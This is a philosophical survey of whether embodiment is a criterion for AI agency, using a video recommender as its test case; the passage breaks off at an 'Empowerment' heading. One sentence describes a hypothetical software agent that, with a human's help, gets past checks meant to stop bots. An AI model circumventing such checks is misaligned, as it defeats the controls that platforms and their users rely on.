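# Embodiment as a criterion for AI agency

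## What is meant by an agent, by embodiment and by a criterion

Embodiment is having a body, and agency is the capacity to act. Researchers in AI, biology and philosophy disagree about how the two are connected. Some define an agent as having a body, others treat a body as one of several factors in how much of an agent a system is, and others leave bodies out. The disagreement now extends to commercial AI products, which Google, Apple and Microsoft market as "agents". Barandiaran and Almendros (2024, *Transforming Agency*) think philosophers and companies often grant this status without argument.

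A video recommender system, a program that chooses which videos a user sees next, shows why it is hard to settle whether embodiment is a criterion for AI agency. Engineers typically train it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program to increase a numerical reward, here the time users spend watching. The finished system pursues a target, learns which videos keep which viewers watching, and runs on physical machines. Yet people commonly call such systems disembodied. Crook's *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* does too, and rates the recommender high on goal-directedness and very low on embodiment. Whether the low rating counts against the recommender being an agent depends on what "agent" and "body" mean, and on how having a body bears on agency.

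### Three families of definition

The broadest definition of an agent comes from *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's AI textbook. By this definition, something is an agent if one can regard it as taking in information about its surroundings through sensors and affecting them through effectors. A person's sensors and effectors include eyes and hands, and a robot's include cameras and motors. A software agent receives keystrokes, file contents and network packets, and acts by writing files, sending packets or displaying something on a screen. Mathematically, an agent's behaviour is a function f: P* → A, where P* is the set of possible perception histories and A is the set of actions. For a toy vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, f can be as simple as "suck if this square is dirty, otherwise move to the other one".

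The recommender clearly qualifies. Russell and Norvig describe a similar program that scans internet news and shows its users the interesting items while selling advertising space. A copy of the recommender's code stored on an unused disk does not qualify, because it takes nothing in and changes nothing. The definition excludes little else. Roli's *Intelligent agents*, lecture slides adapted from the textbook, lists thermostats alongside humans and robots, and Russell and Norvig concede that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that "chooses" to display 4 when someone enters 2 + 2. They reply that this would not help anyone understand the calculator, and that they mean the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. By this definition, then, the recommender is an agent only in a rather weak sense.

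Philosophers of action have usually started from human beings and set stricter conditions for agency. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry calls the standard conception, a being is an agent if and only if it can act intentionally. If you switch on a light and unknowingly alert a burglar, alerting the burglar is still something you did, because it is the same event as, or results from, your intentional act of switching on the light. The standard causal theory explains intentional action as movement caused in the right way by desires, beliefs or intentions. Theequirement that the cause work "in the right way" excludes cases like Donald Davidson's climber, who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and is so unnerved by the thought that his grip loosens. His state of mind caused the movement, but he did not perform an action.

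This account counts the person at the light switch as an agent but not a bacterium, at least on the usual assumption that desires and beliefs are mental representations and that bacteria have none. Many philosophers regard the exclusion of bacteria as a fault. Pacherie (2026) observes in *Agency* that starting from human intentional action makes it difficult to give a positive account of simpler kinds of agency. One can keep the theory by reading it as an account of intentional agency only, which leaves room for the simpler kinds.

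Whether the causal theory counts the recommender as an agent depends on a further dispute about minds. Daniel Dennett holds that it is legitimate to ascribe goals and beliefs to a system whenever doing so predicts its behaviour well. On that view, there is no obvious obstacle to calling the recommender an intentional agent. If the system must also have internal states that really represent things, it is far from clear whether the recommender qualifies. Neither answer depends on whether the recommender has a body. Defenders of the causal theory also count some mental events as actions, such as making a decision, which doesn't require moving a limb.

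Biological definitions of agency focus on where a system's activity comes from. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) object that the textbook definition relies on perception and action without explaining either. They propose three conditions. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, without an observer drawing the boundary (individuality). It must be an active source of its interactions with the environment (interactional asymmetry). It must also regulate those interactions by norms that arise from its own organisation, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standard (normativity).

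Asymmetry is the hardest of these to pin down, since any physical interaction runs both ways. Barandiaran and colleagues write S for the state of the agent, E for the state of the environment, and Q for the conditions under which the two interact:

dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), over some interval T, where p is part of Q

The top two equations are symmetrical because each side affects the other. The bottom one is asymmetrical because a change in the agent's own state alters some of the conditions of the interaction. For example, a diver at the edge of a cliff tenses certain muscles and so goes from standing on rock to falling through air. Someone who slips off the same cliff falls in almost exactly the same way, but did not bring about the change in conditions this way.

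A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions. It builds and repairs its own boundary, it drives its own movement, and the movement helps keep it alive. The tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease does not qualify because, although the person is an individual and the source of the movement, the movement is not governed by a norm. Robots also fall short. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that people usually call a robot an agent because its parts hold together as one moving unit and because its designer finds its behaviour useful, and that in both cases an observer gives the robot its identity. They do not restrict agency to living things, however. Their final definition requires an autonomous organisation that helps to sustain itself by regulating its exchanges with the environment, and someone might in principle build one.

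Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, take a stricter view within the same family. They argue that an organism acts partly from its own internal organisation, whose parts keep one another going (organisational closure), whereas an algorithm's inputs fully determine its outputs. They infer that an AI "agent" has no agency at all. The recommender is therefore an agent by the textbook's definition, a doubtful case by the philosophers', and not an agent by the biologists'. Only the biological family makes anything like a body central, and it requires a self-sustaining organisation rather than arms and legs.

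### Agency, intelligence, consciousness and moral status

A system can be an agent without being intelligent, and perhaps without being aware of anything. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) define an agent as anything that senses and interacts with an environment in a continuous loop. They reserve "intelligent" for agents that also have motivation and can predict, understand causes and learn from experience. They set aside consciousness and feeling as human properties that an intelligent algorithm could lack. When Roli and colleagues write that a bacterium "chooses" among behaviours, they mean that its internal organisation helps to select one, and they state explicitly that the word does not imply awareness, mental states or cognition. But some philosophers have proposed consciousness as a part of agency, according to Crook's survey of the literature.

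Moral status, the standing of a being whose interests count for its own sake, is also distinct from agency. Barandiaran and colleagues consider a kitten that its mother is warming. The mother drives the interaction, so the kitten is not the agent in it, but nobody would conclude that the kitten's comfort matters any less. Moral agency, the capacity to bear moral responsibility, requires more than the capacity to act, and it is also distinct from legal agency. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) points out that children hold legal rights long before they can enter into contracts, and argues that the law could treat an AI system as an agent without supposing it to be a moral one. Whether agency requires a body is a question about the bare capacity to act, and answering it does not settle whether a system has moral status, moral agency or legal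 agency.

### Four roles for a criterion

Authors who call embodiment "a criterion" of agency may mean different things. In the strictest sense, a criterion is a necessary condition, so anything that lacks embodiment is not an agent. Randall Beer's 1995 definition, which Barandiaran and colleagues quote, makes embodiment a necessary condition by defining an agent as an embodied system that pursues goals by its own actions.

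Anything that meets a sufficient condition for agency is an agent. Claims that embodiment is sufficient are hard to defend. Ma and Narayanan hold that embodiment is sufficient but not necessary for intelligence, yet they define it as spatial presence in the physical world, which a stone has. Their claim becomes plausible only if the body already belongs to something that senses and acts. This requirement is a bigger problem for agency, because sensing and acting are most of what the condition was meant to establish. *Defining Agency* avoids the problem by giving three conditions that are each necessary but only jointly sufficient.

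Embodiment can also be one of several dimensions on which a system scores high or low. Crook uses eight: autonomy, goal-directedness, reflexivity, structural coherence, embodiment, flexibility, learning and temporal coherence. Together, the scores form a system's "agential profile", and a low score on one dimension does not disqualify the system as an agent. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) similarly begins with an agent that has sensors, a policy for choosing actions and actuators, in a virtual or physical setting, before considering what embodiment adds.

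In its last role, embodiment is an outward sign, a feature by which people detect agents whether or not it helps make them agents. According to the psychological research that Crook reviews, people recognise agents automatically from some combination of embodiment, self-started movement, goal-directedness and persistence over time. A runner slows down for a growling dog, which has all of these features. A recommender system has few visible ones, and Crook worries that this makes users less guarded with it, though he grants that the evidence on this point is only suggestive.

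A feature can be a good sign of something without being required for it. *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026) rates 93 health-care systems by how closely they couple decisions to actions. Nine of the 16 systems with robotic bodies reached the two upper levels, compared with 13 of the 77 without, an odds ratio of 6.33. The review interprets the results to mean that a body is neither required for the higher levels nor enough to reach them. The figures fit that interpretation, since 13 systems reached the upper levels without bodies and seven robots did not reach them.

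The recommender has no limbs, wheels or other parts that it can sense and move. If a movable body is necessary for agency, the recommender is not an agent, however well it pursues watch time. If such a body is sufficient but not necessary, lacking one doesn't settle the question, since the recommender might qualify in some other way. If a body is one dimension of agency, the recommender scores lower on that dimension, but its scores on the other seven are unaffected. If a body is only a sign of agency, the recommender could be as much of an agent as any robot, but people would be slower to notice.

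Much confusion comes from conflating a property's use as a dimension of agency with its use as a necessary condition. The same property can be both. Crook scores goal-directedness by degree and adds that some amount of it is a plausible necessary condition. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) separates the two uses. It lists five elements that any agent must have at least in part, including a standing intent and the ability to revise after feedback, and calls this minimum "a floor, not a score". A very low score for embodiment counts against a system being an agent only if someone has also argued that agency requires a minimum degree of embodiment.

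### Four senses of embodiment and four test cases

Definitions of embodiment vary as much as definitions of agency. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) allows an embodied system to be physical, biological or simulated, so a robot dog inside a physics simulation can count. The same dog would not meet Ma and Narayanan's definition, which requires a presence in the physical world. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) excludes agents that exist only on the web "without a visual form", which seems to imply that having a visual form, such as an animated face, would count towards embodiment.

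Four senses of "embodiment" matter most for the recommender. Physical implementation means that hardware runs the program, which is true of every working program. A manipulable body is a part of the world that a system senses and moves directly and uses to affect other things, as a person uses a hand. Navigating a space means moving among a set of positions or states by one's own actions, and researchers disagree about whether the space has to be physical. Self-maintenance means that a system acts to maintain the conditions it needs to continue existing, as a cell does when it repairs its membrane.

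In practice, something can have some of these without the others. A bacterium moves its own body through a liquid and rebuilds itself from what it absorbs, but it runs no program. An industrial robot, such as a mechanical arm on an assembly line, can move its parts but relies on technicians to maintain it. A software agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that pursues tasks over many steps by using digital tools. Ma and Narayanan imagine one that runs on a server, keeps its memory in files, writes its own tools and tries to earn a given sum of money online, with a cooperative human who transfers funds and gets it past checks designed to stop bots. Like the recommender, it has hardware but no limbs, so whether either of them has a body depends first on whether hardware counts as one.

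## Physical implementation: why a recommender system's servers are not its body

Crook accepts that a recommender system has to run on hardware, but he scores the system very low on embodiment. Whether he is right depends on what the program takes in, what it controls and how engineers distribute it across machines.

### How a recommender works

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that YouTube was then using, and Crook cites it as an example of the kind of system he means. The program starts from a user's history: the videos it has recommended, the user's clicks and the time spent watching. A neural network condenses this history into a list of numbers called the user state, s. After each new event, the network computes the next state from the previous one and the video involved.

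The program then chooses an item. It stores a list of numbers v_a for every video a, and gives each video a probability that rises with how well v_a matches s:

π(a | s) = exp(s · v_a / T) / Σ_b exp(s · v_b / T)

Here π is the policy, or rule for choosing. The denominator sums over all available videos, which number in the millions. T is normally 1, and a higher value makes the choice more random.

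The system gives no reward for a video that the user doesn't click. The reward for a clicked video depends on what the user does, and the system adds up rewards over the following 4 to 10 hours to get a longer-term total, R.

The last step is the update. The policy depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters θ. A learning rule called REINFORCE shifts them in the direction

R · ∇_θ log π(a | s)

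The second factor is the direction in which the parameters must change to make the program more likely to recommend video *a* to a user in state *s*. Multiplying by *R* makes the change larger when the video led to more reward. Over many updates, the program comes to favour videos that keep similar users watching.

In the simplest version of this loop, the program makes a choice, observes the result and updates immediately. YouTube's program had to learn instead from logs that engineers collected every few hours, and many of the logged choices came from other recommenders on the site. A program that learns from another program's choices tends to copy them. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with ten items, where item 1 earns a reward of 1, item 2 earns 2, and so on, and with logs from a recommender that favoured the worst items. By their formula, a program that ignores where the logs came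 from chooses the best item only 1 time in 22, no more often than the worst. They correct for this by weighting each logged choice by π(a | s) / β(a | s), where β is the probability that the older recommenders would have made it. With this correction, the program learned to choose the best item.

Large recommenders have changed a lot since then. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) adapts Google's Gemini language model to recommend videos on YouTube. It gives each video a short sequence of code words based on its content and on which videos people watch together. The model reads a user's watch history and generates the code of a video to recommend, much as a chatbot generates the next word. Engineers fine-tune it on videos that users clicked, and use a hand-written reward score to decide which clicks to train on. This is supervised learning, but it closely resembles reinforcement learning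 because the training formula, like REINFORCE, multiplies the log-probability of a logged choice by a reward.

Other companies still use reinforcement learning. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommender at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, that handled about a quarter of requests in the main parts of its apps. For a sample of users, the model generates 512 candidate videos, a second network scores how well each suits the user, and training makes the model more likely to generate the high-scoring ones. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) presents a newer version of REINFORCE that, like YouTube's, learns only from logs.

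### Crook's profile of the recommender

Crook treats the recommender as a single deep neural network and gives it the following scores on his eight dimensions of agency.

| Dimension | What it means | Score | Crook's main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Reliably bringing about particular outcomes in varied contexts | High | Training fits all its actions to one objective |
| Structural coherence | Having parts that cooperate | High | Training adjusts the whole network together |
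| Learning | Behaving differently as a result of experience | Fairly high | It copes with sparse data and a vast choice of items, but needs more examples than animals do and can't transfer to other tasks |
| Flexibility | Behaving differently in different contexts | Moderate to high | It tailors its choices to each user, but can't add new kinds of action |
| Autonomy | Starting actions without outside prompting | Low to moderate | It runs unsupervised, but acts only when a user prompts it |
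| Temporal coherence | Coordinating earlier and later actions | Low to moderate | It can plan a series of recommendations, but has no lasting memory |
| Reflexivity | Reflecting on its own preferences, goals and reasons | Very low | It has no machinery for this |
| Embodiment | Being constituted by a physical body embedded in an environment | Very low | See below |

Crook also plots the recommender on a chart with a bacterium, a human and an industrial robot. He describes the chart as purely illustrative and its values as rough estimates. It gives a sense of how the four differ, but no argument should rely on the exact distance between two points.

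Some of the scores suit a single network better than a whole recommender system. The YouTube program that Crook cites was one of many that proposed videos, and a separate model ranked the proposals before users saw any. Kuaishou's older system also worked in stages, and according to the *OneRec Technical Report*, hundreds of competing goals were applied at different points, which made the system less consistent. A high score for structural coherence is hard to justify for such a system. OneRec, which replaces the separate stages with one model, fits the score better. Many systems will probably combine the two designs for some time, since *TGR* (2026) recommends replacing such stages one by one and keeping the existing filters. The low score for temporal coherence is also debatable, because OneRec can use a history of up to 100,000 videos for each user. Crook could reply that this history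 is a record of the user's past that the system consults, not the system's own memory.

On embodiment, Crook gives four reasons for the very low score:

- The recommender has no manipulable body.
- It does not navigate a structured spatial environment. Crook notes that Chris Fields and Michael Levin, who apply the idea of navigation to abstract spaces as well as physical ones, would disagree.
- It is not spatiotemporally continuous. A dog traces one connected path through space and time, and the recommender does not.
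- It does not maintain the physical conditions for its own continued existence.

Crook lists these in a single sentence and doesn't say how much weight each carries. Spatiotemporal continuity appears in his scheme under both embodiment and temporal coherence, so the recommender may be penalized twice for one shortcoming. He also doesn't explain why running on hardware isn't enough to count as embodiment.

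### The argument that implementation is too weak

The missing explanation can be reconstructed as an argument:

1. Some hardware implements every running program.
2. A feature that all running programs share cannot distinguish one running program from another.
3. People who propose embodiment as a criterion of AI agency want it to distinguish between running programs, for example between a robot's controller and a recommender.
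4. So being implemented is not enough for embodiment in their sense. A body must also stand in some special relation to the program.

The claim about what people want from the criterion is the premise most open to dispute. Someone could insist that every running program has a body and accept that embodiment therefore doesn't distinguish between them. Embodiment would then still be a necessary condition for agency, but among programs it would exclude only those that aren't running.

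The argument shows only that servers don't become a recommender's body by running its program. They might still be its body because the program senses them, moves them, or depends on those particular machines.

### Sensing, moving and depending on the servers

Chen and colleagues define their recommender by a set of user states and a set of actions (the items available to recommend). The servers belong to neither set. The program also takes in the page, the device and the time, but these describe the circumstances of a recommendation, not the state of the machines computing it. The OneRec engineers list similar inputs: a user's age and gender, past viewing, and the length and creator of each video. The program has no input for a chip's temperature and no output for slowing the chip down. Running the program heats the chips and changes the contents of their memory, but the program doesn't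 select those effects the way it selects a video.

Suppose engineers copy a recommender model to a second machine, split it across ten machines or move it to another data centre. It still receives viewing histories and recommends videos. If the model neither sensed nor moved its original servers, running it on more servers or different ones doesn't make them its body.

Dependence is a better candidate, because the recommender stops if every machine running it stops. But it doesn't need any particular machine, and engineers routinely take advantage of that. *PROMISE* (2026) reports that Kuaishou has more than 400 million daily users and roughly 50 billion interactions a day, so the company has good reason to spread the work across many machines. OneRec trains on 90 servers with eight graphics processors each. The main part of the network fits on one processor, so each processor can hold a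 copy and work on different data. The much larger tables of numbers that represent users and videos are split across processors.

A separate service uses another copy of OneRec to generate the 512 candidates. It receives new parameters every 1,000 training steps, so the two copies differ slightly between updates. *TAGR* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in a Kuaishou system for advertising in live streams, where training never stops and the machines that serve users receive the latest parameters from time to time. It would be arbitrary to call only one of these copies the real recommender. The OneRec engineers also save the parameters regularly, so they lose little time if hardware fails.

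A company can start a copy of its recommender in Finland, redirect all requests there and then shut down the original machines in Oregon. If the servers were the recommender's body, it would have exchanged its whole body in an afternoon, with no change in what it takes in or what it does. A bacterium also replaces its material, but molecule by molecule, while remaining in one piece.

Whether the recommender lacks spatiotemporal continuity, as Crook claims, depends on what "the recommender" refers to. The claim is false of a single run of the program on a single machine, which is as continuous as a desk lamp. It is true of the set of parameters, which is a pattern that can exist in many places at once and so has no path through space. It is also true of the service that users know, which has lasted through changes of hardware, parameters and even the type of model.

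However, being easy to copy doesn't prevent something from having a body. When a bacterium divides, each of the two resulting cells has a body. A manufacturer can install the same controller program in a hundred robot arms, and the program doesn't depend on any particular arm, just as the recommender doesn't depend on any particular server. Yet each arm can reasonably be considered the body of the copy that runs it, because that copy receives readings from the arm's joints and drives its motors. Depending on one particular piece of hardware is therefore not necessary for having a body. It isn't sufficient either, because a licence that ties software to one computer doesn't give the software a body.

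The lack of spatiotemporal continuity is therefore the weakest of Crook's four reasons. The main reason the servers are not a body is that the recommender neither senses nor moves them, which also distinguishes them from the robot arm.

### Objections from brains, hardware readings and mortal computation

A brain is a physical thing too, and on some accounts it implements a mind much as a computer implements a program. People still count as embodied even if implementation isn't embodiment, because their claim to a manipulable body rests on the brain's connections to eyes, skin and muscles, rather than on the brain alone. Philosophers sometimes imagine a brain in a vat, which a machine keeps alive without limbs or sense organs. That brain would still implement whatever brains implement, but it would have no body to move.

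*Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) instead uses the vat to illustrate the view that a mind is independent of its physical substrate, and compares the dispute over embodied minds to a dispute over whether software can exist without hardware. This merges the question of whether a mind needs a physical substrate with the question of whether it needs a body. The mind in the vat has a substrate, the brain, but lacks the rest of the body. One can doubt that a mind could develop normally in a vat while accepting that the vat contains the hardware. A living brain also differs from a server because it belongs to an organism that keeps itself alive. That difference would remain even if brains did not implement programs.

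A different objection is that engineers could make the program embodied by giving it readings of its own hardware. This would be enough under the scheme for classifying AI designs that Mossbridge (2024) proposes in *Making High-Level AI Design Decisions Explicit Using a "Binary Stream" System-Designation Approach*. In that scheme, an embodied system has continuous access to information about its own hardware and software, such as battery level, processor use and success rates. It need not be able to move anything, just as a paralysed person still has a body. Mossbridge classes a program that picks songs to suit a listener as non-embodied, because it has no continuous access to its own status and learns about the world only when a user does something. A video recommender like Crook's would presumably be non-embodied too.

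The objection is partly right. If a recommender received temperature readings from its processors and switched to a lighter calculation when they ran hot, it would relate to its servers partly as a robot's controller relates to its arm. Copying wouldn't rule this out, because each copy could monitor its own machine. But the servers would then count as a body because of the new readings and controls, since they already ran the program just as well without them. Mossbridge classifies the song program as non-embodied even though it also runs on hardware, which supports the same conclusion.

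Readings alone may not be enough. A recommender could receive a temperature figure and learn to ignore it because it made no difference to watch time. The comparison with a paralysed person also relies on much more than access to data, since that person's body keeps them alive and most paralysed people can still move some part of their body. Mossbridge, who acknowledges that such choices lie on a continuum, offers a definition that is useful for sorting designs, but it gives no reason to think that adding a temperature sensor makes a program more of an agent.

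The most serious challenge comes from "mortal computation", a term the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2022 for computation that ends with the hardware that performs it. An ordinary program, in contrast, is a sequence of operations drawn from a processor's instruction set, its fixed list of basic operations, and any processor with the same instruction set can run it. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) quotes Hinton as calling the knowledge in such a program immortal because it "does not die when the hardware dies".

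*A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains how a network could come to depend on particular hardware. Engineers could save energy by building chips whose own physics performs a calculation, instead of simulating the calculation with digital operations. Manufacturing leaves small differences between such chips. A network that learns on one chip adjusts to its peculiarities, so what the network has learned is tied to that chip. The energy savings could be large. Ororbia and Friston report that moving data between a processor and separate memory uses nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic itself.

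The argument about copying would not apply to such a system, but as far as anyone can tell, it does apply to present recommenders. Kleiner defines a computation as immortal if it consists of basic operations from some reference set, such as an instruction set, and as mortal otherwise. He concludes that all contemporary AI is immortal. The processors he names as having instruction sets include the kinds used to train OneRec and PLUM.

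Even in future systems, a computation may be less tied to a particular chip than the word "mortal" suggests. Kleiner distinguishes two readings of Hinton. A mortal computation either goes beyond what any conventional digital computer does, or is an ordinary computation that outsiders don't fully know. If the second reading is correct, someone who measured the chip precisely enough could presumably copy the computation, and its mortality would be only a practical limit.

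Suppose, though, that engineers built a video recommender on a chip it could never leave. It would depend on that chip and be spatiotemporally continuous, so one of Crook's four reasons would no longer apply. But it would still only take in viewing histories and recommend videos. It would not sense the chip, move it or do anything to preserve it. Its score for embodiment should rise a little, but the chip would not be a body in the sense that a robot's arm is.

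Ororbia and Friston count mortal computing as a form of embodied intelligence, but the mortal computer they describe does more than run a program that cannot leave its chip. It also takes an active part in producing the information it processes, and its behaviour is tied to its efforts to persist. Those further features give their view most of its plausibility, since a light bulb also stops for good when its hardware fails but makes no effort to last longer.

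### Embedded without a body

A program without a body is still part of the world it acts on. Researchers call this being embedded, which is easy to confuse with being embodied. Those who study embodied cognition usually argue that the kind of body a creature has shapes how it thinks. Embeddedness requires only that an agent be a physical part of its surroundings. The textbook definition of an agent's behaviour, as a function from perceptions to actions, leaves out the machine that computes the function, even though that machine takes time, uses electricity and can break.

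These physical limits affect what people see. According to the OneRec engineers, Kuaishou's recommenders have had to handle more than 400,000 requests a second and answer each in under half a second, which often keeps the models small. The engineers found that recommendations improved as OneRec generated more candidates, but they stopped at 512 because they judged the gain from 1,024 too slight for the extra computation. *TGR* requires each new model to stay within the response time and processor budget of the one it replaces.

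A recommender also changes the data it later learns from. YouTube's program trained on records of what earlier recommenders had shown, so videos they had promoted heavily tended to be promoted even more. When Chen and colleagues corrected for this in a live test, the share of proposals from outside the most heavily promoted videos nearly tripled. The program could affect its surroundings, and receive those effects as training data, without having a body.

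Embeddedness, like implementation, does not show that something is an agent, since a stone is embedded too. It does rule out the idea that a bodiless program exists apart from physical events. An engineer can stop the recommender by cutting the power to its servers, even though its user states and actions include neither the engineer nor the power supply.

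## A body that can be moved and used: robots, virtual bodies and software agents

When people ask whether an AI system has a body, most probably mean a manipulable body, one that the system senses and moves directly, as a robot's controller senses and moves the robot's arm. It is less clear what "directly" means here and whether the body has to be physical.

### Sensing, moving and contiguity

Miller (2025), in *An Eye for an 'I'*, defines embodiment in three stages. A thing is a body if it is a connected piece of matter. A thinking thing has a body if it is a body and can sense the external world. It is embodied if it can also directly control the movement of some objects in that world.

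Miller supports the sensing requirement by changing a thought experiment of the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna. Avicenna imagined an adult who comes into existence floating in space, with nothing to see, hear or touch. Miller thinks this person has a body, because the sense organs are there even if nothing stimulates them. But he concludes that someone born without any senses does not truly have a body, because surgeons could remove that person's brain and keep it alive in a laboratory without the person ever knowing. That conclusion sounds odd, since a doctor could still weigh the person or set their broken leg. It is more plausible as a claim about whether the body makes any difference to the mind, which is the more useful question to ask about a program and its hardware.

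Miller and Mossbridge disagree about whether embodiment requires the ability to move. On Miller's account, a completely paralyzed person who can see and hear but can't move even their eyes has a body but is not embodied. Mossbridge thinks continuous readings of one's own hardware are enough, and so would call the same person embodied. The disagreement is partly about what "embodied" means, but it matters for AI because a server that only monitors its own temperature would be embodied on Mossbridge's account but not on Miller's.

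Requiring a body to be contiguous would show where one thinker's body ends and prevent a thinker from having several bodies. Miller nevertheless drops this requirement for the parts that sense and move. If a smart-home device can sense, and can switch lights and fans in other rooms, Miller would count it as embodied even though only a signal links it to them. Early robots support this decision. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, notes that Shakey, a mobile robot from the late 1960s, and its best-known successors all used offboard computers. It would be strange to say that Shakey had no body because its computer was elsewhere.

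Without contiguity, the boundary of a body depends entirely on the word "directly". Miller explains the word by comparison with people, who can move a hand just by willing it but must first move some part of their body to move a lamp. A program has no part it can move just by willing it, because all its outputs are signals that pass through wires and usually through other programs. A workable reading is that a program moves something directly if it responds reliably to the program's output and no one else decides whether to comply. A motor meets this condition, but a person choosing whether to click on a video does not. This reading still has some odd results, such as two devices sharing a body part if they control the same lamp, but they seem tolerable.

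### Six notions of embodiment

Researchers have used "embodiment" to mean much more than having limbs. Ziemke (2003), in *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?*, sorts the term's uses in cognitive science and AI into six groups. The last column of the table below applies them to the video recommender, which Ziemke does not discuss.

| Notion | What it requires | Does the recommender qualify? |
|---|---|---|
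| Structural coupling | The system and its environment can each disturb the other's state | Yes |
| Historical | The system reflects a history of interaction with its environment | Probably, if training on users' behaviour counts |
| Physical | A physical body, or in a stricter version, sensors and motors | Only through its hardware, and not in the stricter version |
| Organismoid | A body that resembles an organism's in form or in its senses and movements | No |
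| Organismic | A living body that produces and maintains itself | No |
| Social | Postures, gestures and expressions that play a part in social interaction | No |

Structural coupling is so broad that it includes rocks. Quick and colleagues, whose 1999 definition Ziemke quotes, use the example of a granite outcrop on the Antarctic tundra. The wind disturbs the granite and the granite disturbs the flow of air, so the outcrop counts as embodied. Riegler (2002), in *When is a cognitive system embodied?*, complains that nobody seems able to define embodiment without letting in such trivial cases. He proposes, as Ziemke reports it, that a system is embodied if it has gained competence in the environment in which it developed. He allows that computer programs could qualify if they organise themselves and do not simply follow an explicit design. A recommender that learned its policy from millions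 of viewers arguably comes closer to that standard than many factory robots do.

A manipulable body corresponds to the stricter version of physical embodiment. Ziemke considered treating that version as a separate notion, "sensorimotor embodiment", but decided against it because it is hard to say how sensors and motors differ from any other channel through which things disturb one another. For programs, there is at least a partial answer, because engineers specify a program's inputs and outputs, as nobody can for a rock. Chen and colleagues specified them for their recommender when they defined its user states and actions.

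The organismoid notion highlights what a body's shape can do. Ziemke describes a small wheeled robot that imitated the way crickets find one another by sound. Its builders set two microphones as far apart as a cricket's ears, which reduced the processing the robot needed to respond to the right frequencies, though its body was otherwise very different from a cricket's. A well-designed body can therefore replace some computation, but a robot that did the extra computation instead would not obviously be less of an agent.

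### Physical robots or software environments

Brooks made the best-known case for giving AI systems physical bodies. Shakey and similar robots built a model of their surroundings, worked out a plan inside the model and then carried it out. They were extremely slow, even though they had the most powerful computers available and mostly worked in static surroundings that researchers had prepared for them. Stanford's CART robot lost track of its position because the shadows moved with the sun. Brooks points out that planning inside a model gave other researchers a framework they could work in without testing their ideas on a real robot.

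His alternative was to build complete robots that deal with a changing world through real sensors. In his account, having a body means that the robot experiences the world directly and that its actions immediately affect what it senses. Some of the robot's intelligence then comes from its physical contact with its surroundings, so it does not need a detailed internal model.

Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, replied that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient for AI research, even for someone who wants to study complete agents in real environments. Operating systems and databases are real environments too, he argued, and experiments in them are cheaper and need less specialised expertise. Researchers can also work on planning without first solving the mechanics of vision and movement. He called programs that act in such environments "softbots". Etzioni and Weld (1994),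 in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, described one that searched the early internet. Its effectors included e-mail, file transfer and commands for handling files, and its sensors included search services such as Archie and Gopher.

Much of Brooks's complaint does not apply to the softbot. It had to plan with incomplete information while other people changed the internet, so it could not rely on a simplified model invented by its designers. It did lack the immediate physical feedback that Brooks valued. But Brooks and the softbot's designers were arguing about how to study intelligence. Even if Brooks were right that bodiless systems make poor models of intelligence, a softbot could still be an agent, though perhaps not a very intelligent one.

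Predictions about which abilities require a body have a mixed record. Brooks recounts that in the late 1940s Alan Turing thought a machine would need sense organs and locomotion to learn languages, so he recommended starting with games and code-breaking, which need little contact with the outside world. Language models have since learned to use language from text, although Miller notes that they need far more of it than people do.

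### Predicting the effects of one's own outputs

Embodiment can also be defined by how a system uses its inputs and outputs, whatever its body is made of. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues take this approach in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 report that lists features that might indicate consciousness in an AI system. They count a system as embodied if it models how its outputs affect its inputs and uses that model in perception or control. Agency is a separate item on their list. Huang, Wake and colleagues (2024) summarise it in *Position Paper* as the capacity to learn from feedback, make decisions in pursuit of goals and adapt when goals conflict.

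People constantly rely on such a model. When you turn your head, the image on your retina sweeps sideways, yet the room does not seem to spin. In Miller's account, the brain sends a copy of each movement command to its sensory systems, which use it to predict and discount the resulting sensations. Miller also cites an experiment in which people estimated the position of their hand after moving it in the dark. The researchers took the results as evidence that the nervous system simulates the movements it commands. A robot could similarly predict how its camera image should shift when its wheels turn, and treat any other shift as a sign that something else had moved.

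Butlin, Long and colleagues applied their definition to PaLM-E, a language model that Google connected to robots, to a system that controlled a simulated rodent, and to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which controlled a figure in a simulated three-dimensional world. They judged the Adaptive Agent the most likely of the three to be embodied, although it has no physical body and was not trained mainly to control a virtual one. By this definition, a program connected to a robot isn't necessarily embodied.

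Huang and colleagues say that their system, a model for robots, games and health care, meets the definition because it learns from the relationship between its actions and their outcomes. But learning that an action turned out well is not the same as predicting what one will sense after doing it. They also say that their agent, once trained, can plan its next actions without feedback from the environment, and that current agents generally do not learn through continuous interaction. Their claim needs evidence that the system contains a model that makes such sensory predictions, and that it uses this model.

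Some recommenders might meet the definition. YouTube's REINFORCE program learned which choices led to reward, and that doesn't require predicting its next input. OneRec comes closer, because the network that scores its candidate videos in effect predicts how the user will respond, and those predictions shape later choices. But a factory arm that replays a fixed path may contain no such model. Living bodies make such a model useful, but the definition doesn't separate systems with movable parts from those without.

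### Empowerment

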